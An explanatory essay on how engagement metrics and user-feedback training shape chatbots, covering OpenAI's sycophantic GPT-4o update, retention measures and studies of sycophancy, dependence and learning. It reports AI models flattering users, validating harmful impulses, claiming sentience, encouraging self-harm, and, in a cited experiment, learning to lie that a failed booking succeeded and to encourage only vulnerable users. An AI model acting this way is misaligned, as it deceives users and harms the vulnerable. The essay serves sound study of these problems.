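As with survey answers in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets, and giving a useful signal too much can do harm. In an invented example, a frank answer about a weak business plan has a quality of 0.8 and a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer has a quality of 0.5 and a 90% chance. If the score is quality plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up, training favours the flattering answer when *w* is above 0.6.

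GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024, learned a great deal from user signals. ChatGPT showed people two responses side by side, millions of times a day, and recorded which they preferred. Engineers trained the model to produce the kind of response that won, a method they called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), describes this training. Low (2025) reprinted the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

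Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people choose between two models' answers. Daily active users also rose, by what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. People may have been responding to improvements the tests did not cover, such as clearer writing. Still, some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

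### The update called HH

For an update planned for April 2025, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some ChatGPT users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

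HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

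OpenAI describes the warning more vaguely in its own account. It says some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The accounts agree that OpenAI had to choose between the testers' misgivings and good results from users, and that it went with the user results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

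OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately began posting examples of absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

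Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT did not get a new default model until GPT-5 in August.

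Test users liked HH and the public hated it, but the loudest critics were not a random sample. They were looking at a collection of the worst examples, while people in the test usually saw only their own conversations. Most ordinary users may have kept liking it. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported that people used ChatGPT less that weekend. The best reason for withdrawing HH was that it gave bad answers, whether or not users enjoyed them.

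### How training and testing each contributed

Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account in May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The Times' sources similarly said that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

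The ratings were probably an important cause, but nobody has published an estimate of how much they contributed. OpenAI called its findings an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

HH was so agreeable because of its training, and it reached the public because of its results in A/B tests. OpenAI judges those tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, much the same evidence it had used to train HH. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in such tests. The Model Behavior team supplied some of the other kind of evidence OpenAI needed, but none of the tests that models had to take before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which makes Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

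GG, the version before HH, was also sycophantic, so the training was probably already making the models sycophantic. If only HH had been sycophantic, an unlucky choice among the candidates might have explained it. But OpenAI may well have chosen GG based on similar tests, so GG's sycophancy does not rule out the selection process as a cause.

A company could end up with a flattering model even if it never trained on ratings. Suppose it makes three versions of a model that differ slightly by accident, and releases whichever brings the most people back the next day. The figures are invented, and the company can see only the last column.

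| Version | Return because the answers were useful | Return because they enjoyed the flattery | Total returning, per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| 2 | 410 | 0 | 410 |
| 3 | 395 | 30 | 425 |

The company releases version 3, which is the least useful. Its engineers then make three variations on version 3 and choose again. The model can become flattering without anyone intending it, because in each round the engineers keep whatever raised the return rate. Other behaviors could spread this way, such as ending every answer with a question or hiding uncertainty so that people don't try a competitor. Better answers also raise the return rate, but they are harder to produce.

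The main objection is that each A/B test has very little influence on the model. Choosing one version out of four provides at most two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so if each had been a choice among four versions, the total would be at most ten bits. Training on side-by-side comparisons could draw on millions of answers a day, each worth up to one bit. Many of those answers are careless or repeat what others have said, but together they still provide far more information than the tests. On this view, a model's character comes almost entirely from its training, and A/B tests only make small adjustments.

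This seems right about the direct effect of tests on a model, but OpenAI also used the results to decide how to train the next one. According to the Journal article that Low reprinted, GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, despite the warnings. A popularity test supplies only a few bits of information, but if those bits determine which training method a company uses, the method then puts far more pressure on the model than the test could. A test used as a final check can do harm with only one bit, as when OpenAI decided to release HH.

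Small tests are also poor at detecting rare harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people. If a new version raised that number to ten, the difference could easily be due to chance, and losing or gaining three people would not noticeably change the return rate.

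In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even if its A/B results were good. It also became more committed to A/B testing that September, when it bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, for $1.1 billion in shares (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*). OpenAI already used Statsig's software and said it had been central to how the company released products and learned from them.

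### What a return visit can mean

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI played down time spent and clicks but said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It added that its goals match its users' goals, because people who get real help will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term.

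Measuring how often people return puts OpenAI in a better position than YouTube was in 2012, when it began to prioritize watch time. An assistant that answers a tax question in two minutes instead of seven does no worse on OpenAI's measure. OpenAI also began showing reminders during long sessions, asking whether it was a good time for a break. Such reminders would hurt a company that had to increase minutes of use, but they have little effect on OpenAI's measure, because someone who stops at eleven at night and comes back in the morning still counts as a user on both days.

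OpenAI's own test of HH in April had already contradicted the claim, because people returned more often to that version and the company soon judged it to be worse. People might have tired of the flattery in a longer test, but the Times reported that a series of sycophantic updates had increased use that spring. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) also says that making the model less sycophantic reduced engagement, though it gives no figures.

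People also come back for reasons other than usefulness, such as habit. Turley thinks many people need months to learn what they can hand over to an AI, which would explain why some return after drifting away. But return visits would also rise if people were only getting into the habit of asking. OpenAI could learn more by asking a random group of users to stop using ChatGPT for a few weeks, as economists did with Facebook, and seeing what they missed.

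Dependence is more worrying. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August, some people wrote on the discussion site Reddit that they had lost their only friend. Turley told Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, that he had not wanted to build this and regarded it as a side effect. One user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as a measure of success, which is right if success means that people come back every day.

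Some people who used ChatGPT for hours every day came to serious harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Reports like these can't establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, and OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT's causal role is unsettled. But these users raised the return rate just as other users did, and the same was true of users in crisis at Character.AI. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst average outcomes.

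Lock-in can also raise retention. ChatGPT's memory makes it more useful, because people don't have to explain their circumstances each time. It also makes leaving harder, because they would have to explain everything again to a rival. Turley named memory among the features that had improved retention, but the retention figure can't show how much each effect contributed. If people could take their stored memories to another assistant and still chose to stay, that would be much better evidence that they preferred ChatGPT.

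People also come back because they haven't finished. OpenAI's preference for measuring return visits over longer periods reduces this problem, since one incomplete answer is unlikely to keep someone coming back for three months, but doesn't remove it. Suppose someone has six tax questions over three months. Assistant A answers each in one visit, while assistant B always leaves something out, so the person has to come back the next day. Both assistants keep their user for three months, but B's user is active on twelve days and A's on six, so B still scores higher on a count of daily users.

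OpenAI's argument about subscriptions is weaker because few users pay. Subscribers have to decide that ChatGPT is worth $20 a month or more, which is a more deliberate judgement than opening an app. But Turley put their number at about 20 million when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, or just under 3%. He also declined to rule out advertising, a business that OpenAI's executives were publicly explaining by February 2026.

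Turley recognised that usage figures could mislead. Although GPT-5's early numbers looked good, many of ChatGPT's keenest users were complaining, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. He told Heath that the data might not capture how these users felt, and that basing decisions on very short-term metrics is usually a way to ruin a product.

### Code orange and code red

Two months later, in October 2025, the numbers looked worse, and Turley declared a "code orange". He told staff that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever before. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a code orange in the spring, in response to sycophancy.

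A company can meet such a goal in more than one way:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. If they used it on an average of 3.5 days a week, it would have 400 million daily users. OpenAI could raise that to 420 million by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to use ChatGPT on an average of 3.675 days a week, which is one extra day about every six weeks. The goal did not distinguish between these two kinds of growth. The first is easy to defend if the new users find ChatGPT helpful, but whether the extra day benefits existing users depends on why they came back.

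OpenAI continued its safety work while pursuing the goal. That month it said another update had made responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines 65% less common. Altman also announced that the serious problems had been mitigated, so ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend for those who wanted it. People could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". Deliberately choosing a personality is better evidence of what someone wants than an extra visit, though a person becoming dependent on a chatbot may also choose the friendly one.

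On Monday 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red". In a memo he called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to the Associated Press (2025). OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising and shopping agents, which would have brought in money. The company planned to end the code red after eight weeks, but it was still in force in February, when Heath (2026) interviewed Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, for *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*.

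Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI's top priority in improving the model should be "better use of user signals", and he gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what that would achieve. Schechner and colleagues considered this significant because user signals had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. They reported that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits.

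Engineers could make "better use" of the signals without giving them more weight. As OpenAI had pointed out in May, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so engineers could use it to find errors for experts to check. The company said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and safety testing. LM Arena is a harder choice to defend because it collects the same kind of quick side-by-side judgement as OpenAI's own comparisons. A model trained on those judgements could rise on the leaderboard without becoming more useful over a month.

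### What OpenAI's rivals counted

OpenAI was responding mainly to Google. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, reported that Google's Gemini assistant had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from more than 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the two user totals suggest, because its 800 million was a weekly figure. A weekly count misses most people who use an assistant only once a month, whereas a monthly count includes them.

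Google gave these figures to investors, and they don't show how it chose between versions of Gemini. The same caution applies to most of the industry, because a company can announce one metric, set its staff's goals by another and train its models on a third.

For Anthropic, Kahn and colleagues gave a share of the business market instead of a number of users. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that share at 40%, compared with 27% for OpenAI, though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI disputes the figures. Business customers may be harder to flatter, since a programmer soon discovers whether the code runs. But AI companies often charge businesses by the amount of text a model processes, so a model that takes three attempts can bring in more money than one that succeeds on the first. A share of spending would then have some of the same faults as minutes of use.

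Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, went back to measuring time. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that in meeting after meeting in 2025 Musk championed "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the meetings, and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. Musk had already promoted a similar figure at X. In January 2024 he posted a chart showing a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds of use, or about 100 million hours, as Robison (2024) reported in Fortune. Neither measure included the word "unregretted", although Musk had made unregretted time X's official goal.

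xAI staff wrote the pursuit of attention into the instructions for Grok's companion characters, so it did not depend on training or A/B tests. The instructions told one character, Ani, to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. They told another to throw in a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. The Post obtained the instructions from the code of Grok's website. They are much clearer evidence of intent than the clingy goodbyes of other companion apps, which could have had several causes.

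In July 2025 Business Insider reported on Omni, a Meta project to train chatbots to send users unprompted messages that followed up on earlier conversations. The project was for chatbots that people build with Meta's AI Studio software. Meta confirmed that it was working on the feature, according to Stuff (2025). In guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, Alignerr, a firm that labels training data, gave the aim as providing value to users and ultimately improving "re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* notes strict limits on the messages.

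Follow-up messages from a chatbot make return visits much harder to interpret, even when they are welcome, as one might be to someone who asked for help preparing for an interview and hears from the chatbot the evening before. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 20 would come back within a week without prompting. If the chatbot writes to the other 80 and a quarter of them reply, retention doubles from 20% to 40%, although the chatbot's answers are no better. OpenAI's way of counting would make someone an active user even if they replied only to ask the chatbot to stop.

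## Does heavier use of a chatbot go with benefit? Studies from 2024 to 2026

Companies that count return visits usually assume that people come back because a chatbot helped them. Since 2024, researchers have checked this by measuring both how much people used a chatbot, or wanted to use it again, and a separate outcome, such as loneliness or an exam mark. Few randomly assigned the amount of use. Most varied the chatbot's behaviour instead. Others compared heavy users with light ones, which can't establish whether the use caused the difference.

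### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what training on thumbs-up ratings could lead to if some people approve of answers that harm them. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model rated its replies as simulated users would, and the researchers trained the Meta model on these ratings in repeated rounds until the ratings stopped improving.

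In one scenario, the user wanted to book a flight, but the booking software returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a therapy scenario, users who wanted to take drugs or turn violent rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to provide it.

Not everyone in therapy would reward such answers, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company would hardly notice this in its overall ratings. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users normally give a thumbs up, including 4 of the 20 who are vulnerable. If harmful encouragement raises that 4 to 18, the company would see its approval rate improve slightly, from 70% to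 71.4%.

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. It often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

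All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided how these users would react. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn in training when some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many people do. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is evidence that real ratings can push a model towards flattery, though its effects were much milder than those in the experiment.

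### Advice that people wanted more of

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery with real people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

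The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a version that endorsed what the person had done or one that disapproved of it. Afterwards, people answered questions on seven-point scales.

| After one conversation | Endorsing version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief of having been in the right | 25% higher |
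| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the responses' quality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute that the Reddit forum had judged against them and read a single response, either endorsing or disapproving. The endorsing response raised their belief that they were in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

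A company that tested these two versions on ratings and intended return visits would release the one that left people less willing to make amends. But some of the 13% gap may reflect people's dislike of being told they behaved badly rather than a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare. They also measured only what people intended to do and didn't check who came back.

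The live conversations are weaker evidence of bad judgement than the imagined disputes. The researchers deliberately asked participants about ambiguous conflicts of their own, and no outsider had decided who was at fault, so some who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral version, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. Their main experiment randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

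| Outcome | Sycophantic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| How much better understood people felt by others than by the chatbot (points on a 7-point scale) | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (out of 7) | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | no detectable difference | |
| Feeling understood by other people | no detectable difference | |
| Intellectual humility, or openness to being wrong | no detectable difference | |

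People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Yet they were less satisfied with their contact with other people, even though they had as much of it as the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did, with none of the effort of explaining themselves. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take more effort.

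The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a point (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory before they began, so the result should be replicated. The comparison group used a neutral chatbot, so the result doesn't show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no chatbot. Emotional well-being did not differ between the sycophantic group and the other two chatbot groups.

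Because the researchers fixed the number of conversations, session counts would have shown almost no difference between the three chatbots, although one of them apparently had a negative effect outside the conversation.

Another of their experiments, with 1,099 people, complicates the earlier findings on conflicts. After a single conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were as ready to consider the other person's perspective as those who had talked to a neutral one, and they blamed the other person no more. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But part of the effect they attributed to flattery could have come from the disapproving chatbot in their study, which may have made people more willing to apologise.

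People also chose flattery when they had alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots, without labels, and pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% in an even split. Even this deliberate choice reflected how the conversation felt more than how good the advice was. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

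### Minutes of use and loneliness

Everyone in these experiments used a chatbot for roughly the same time, but a trial by MIT and OpenAI let the time vary. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

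People averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, though individuals ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and had more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. This held after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier scores.

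Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, however, so the extra use could be a cause of loneliness or a result of it. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he might become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes every night. His data would strengthen the link between minutes and loneliness even if the conversations were helping him. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't solve this, because the break-up came later. Researchers could separate the two explanations by assigning some people to 5 minutes a day and others to 20.

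Minutes of use and problematic use are linked partly by definition, since the scale measures excessive use, among other things. Other research has a similar problem. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes research in which spending more and more time with a chatbot is one feature of emotional dependence. If time counts as a symptom on a questionnaire, heavy users will score higher whether or not they are worse off.

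The researchers did assign the type of chatbot, and those results look different. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people who typed. At equal amounts of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, so the most-used version did not have the worst outcomes. But this comparison may make the voice look better than it was. If the voice led people to talk for longer, and talking for longer made them more dependent, adjusting for use would hide that part of its effect. The advantages of both voices also faded among people who used them most.

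In the trial, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but they were less dependent on ChatGPT. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. These results don't support a simple rule that using a chatbot for facts is safer than using it for feelings.

Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, but so did socialising. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the holidays caused either change.

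In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also surveyed users outside the trial. They compared 1,743 people who had at some point been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on a single day with 2,333 ordinary voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

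In an automated scan of more than 3 million conversations, a small number of people accounted for much of the emotional content. An average across all users would therefore be a poor guide to the people most likely to be affected. The survey may also have missed some of these people, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Other surveys have found similar links. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites one of 404 people in which longer sessions went with more problematic use, which went with more loneliness. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't establish which came first. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can accompany casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or heavy emotional reliance. The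 first two probably don't call for a warning, but minutes of use alone don't distinguish them from the third.

### Wanting more and liking less

Retention depends on whether people want to return, which can change separately from how much they enjoy each visit. Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned people to different strengths of this adjustment. Some people discussed emotional matters with the model and others discussed politics, over 20 daily sessions.

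People liked the relationship-seeking versions better at first, but the appeal declined over the month, even as they became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

A company that measured only return visits could take the growing attachment as a sign that its product was improving. To notice the decline in enjoyment, it would have to ask people about it after each session. The participants were on a daily schedule, so the experiment doesn't establish how many would have kept coming back on their own, or whether the attachment would have faded once the novelty wore off.

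### What people rated highly in real conversations

Experiments can't ethically expose people to the worst outcomes, so the evidence on those comes from records of real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. It estimates how many messages remained in a conversation after each message, based on that message's content and position. After a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was on average more than 50% longer. Conversations also continued for unusually long after romantic messages.

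The average conversation in these records had about 82 messages, but half had 14 or fewer. A few enormous conversations account for the difference.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages in these conversations. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Since everyone in the study had been harmed, we can't use the study to estimate how often long conversations go wrong. It also doesn't establish that romantic talk prolonged the conversations, because someone already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare love.

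Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) examined a much broader set of conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. They used a language model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

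Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgement and been harmed, for example by sending a message it wrote for them and then regretting it. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably.

People may not have noticed that a belief was false, so they couldn't reflect it in their ratings. But only some users leave ratings, and the researchers could see what happened later only if the person mentioned it to Claude.

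### Whether heavy users are addicted

Words such as "addiction" suggest that heavy use is itself a harm, but there is little evidence for that. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that none showed true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

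They defined attachment and problematic use strictly. A person is attached to a chatbot, in the psychological sense, only if they want to stay close to it, turn to it in distress, draw enough security from it to explore the world, and suffer when separated from it. Use is problematic only if the person loses control of it, lets it crowd out the rest of life, or continues despite real harm. Someone who spends four hours a day with ChatGPT because it helps them do their job meets none of these conditions.

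The review is not exhaustive, and the reviewers had to reconstruct their list of studies after losing the records of their original search. A lack of good evidence for addiction also doesn't show that nobody is addicted. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research, led by Karen Shen of the University of British Columbia and presented that April, which found that some people develop addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives. The researchers thought chatbot design could be partly to blame. Both findings could be right, because some people can lose control of a habit before researchers have shown that it is a separate disorder.

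People may also keep using a chatbot because they have nothing better. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour without being judged. Some also described becoming dependent, or hearing only their own side of a story repeated back to them. Many kept using the chatbot despite such worries, because therapy was too expensive or they didn't want to burden their friends. One could not afford therapy at $200, or even at a discounted rate.

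These users seem to have returned partly because they had no better option, like the students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else was there. A sample of 18 people who already relied on chatbots can't establish how common this is, but it does show that a regular user may want something else.

A chatbot can still be much better than no care. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) of a chatbot built for therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. Those who used it spent more than six hours with it on average, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of the waiting-list group. The trial compared some use with none, so it doesn't establish that longer use would have helped more. Its results also don't carry over to general-purpose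 chatbots, which nobody designed or tested as treatments.

### Gains at work and in class

The best evidence that more use can go with more benefit comes from work and education, where researchers can measure more than how people feel. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced solved roughly 30% more. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely gained about 25%, while those who followed them least gained about 10%.

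Following suggestions is a form of use, so use and benefit rose together here. However, the workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who found its suggestions most helpful probably followed more of them. The employer also introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an after-school English programme in Nigeria in which teenagers used Microsoft's Copilot with teachers present. A random draw decided who got a place. After six weeks, pupils with a place were 0.23 standard deviations ahead in English, and those who attended more sessions gained more. The overall gain is good evidence that the programme worked. The link with attendance is weaker evidence, because keen pupils would probably both attend more and learn more. The trial also cannot separate Copilot's contribution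 from that of the teachers and the extra hours of English.

More learning doesn't always take more time. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and spent 49 minutes with it compared with 60 minutes in class. However, the students were motivated, and the instructors had built the tutor around carefully prepared lessons.

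How the chatbot helps also matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students one of three ways to practise mathematics, then gave them an exam to take without help.

| Help during practice | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A standard chatbot interface | 48% higher | 17% lower |
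| A version that gave hints prepared by teachers | 127% higher | about the same |

The students with the standard chatbot had done better on their practice tasks than those with no AI, so even a count of successful tasks would have made the chatbot look better than no AI. Many had simply asked it for the answers, and the harm showed up only in an exam taken without it.

### Which counts tracked benefit

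The results depend more on what people were doing than on how much they did it.

| Count | Setting | What it went with |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions followed | Customer support | More problems solved per hour |
| Sessions attended | English lessons with a teacher present | Higher test scores |
| Minutes | University physics | More learning in less time |
| Minutes per day | Month of conversation with ChatGPT | More loneliness and dependence, with the cause unknown |
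| Stated wish to return | Advice on personal conflicts | Less willingness to make amends |
| Thumbs up | Real conversations with Claude | Higher risk of false beliefs or borrowed judgements |

The first two counts tracked benefit most closely. In both cases, an employer or school had set the task and someone checked the result. People had little reason to keep using a tool that didn't help, and a poor answer would probably show up in a customer complaint or on a test. Inexperienced support workers gained far more than their experienced colleagues, who may have learned little from the suggestions.

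In personal conversations, the user is often the only judge of the result. A wish to return is some evidence of how the user experienced the conversation, and for someone who mainly wants company, a good experience may be a real benefit. But people who wanted to know whether to apologise to a friend were more inclined to return to the chatbot that made them less likely to apologise.

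## Advertising, agents and the search for better measures in 2026

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would soon test advertisements in ChatGPT. Its announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), set out five principles for the ads, and the last includes a promise about engagement: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The labelled ads would appear below answers for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI said that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations.

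The people who see these ads mostly use ChatGPT outside work, where nobody checks the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that about three-quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6% on Go were unrelated to work in September 2026. An employer or a customer will often notice a bad answer at work, but someone who asks at home which mattress to buy may never find out that the advice was poor.

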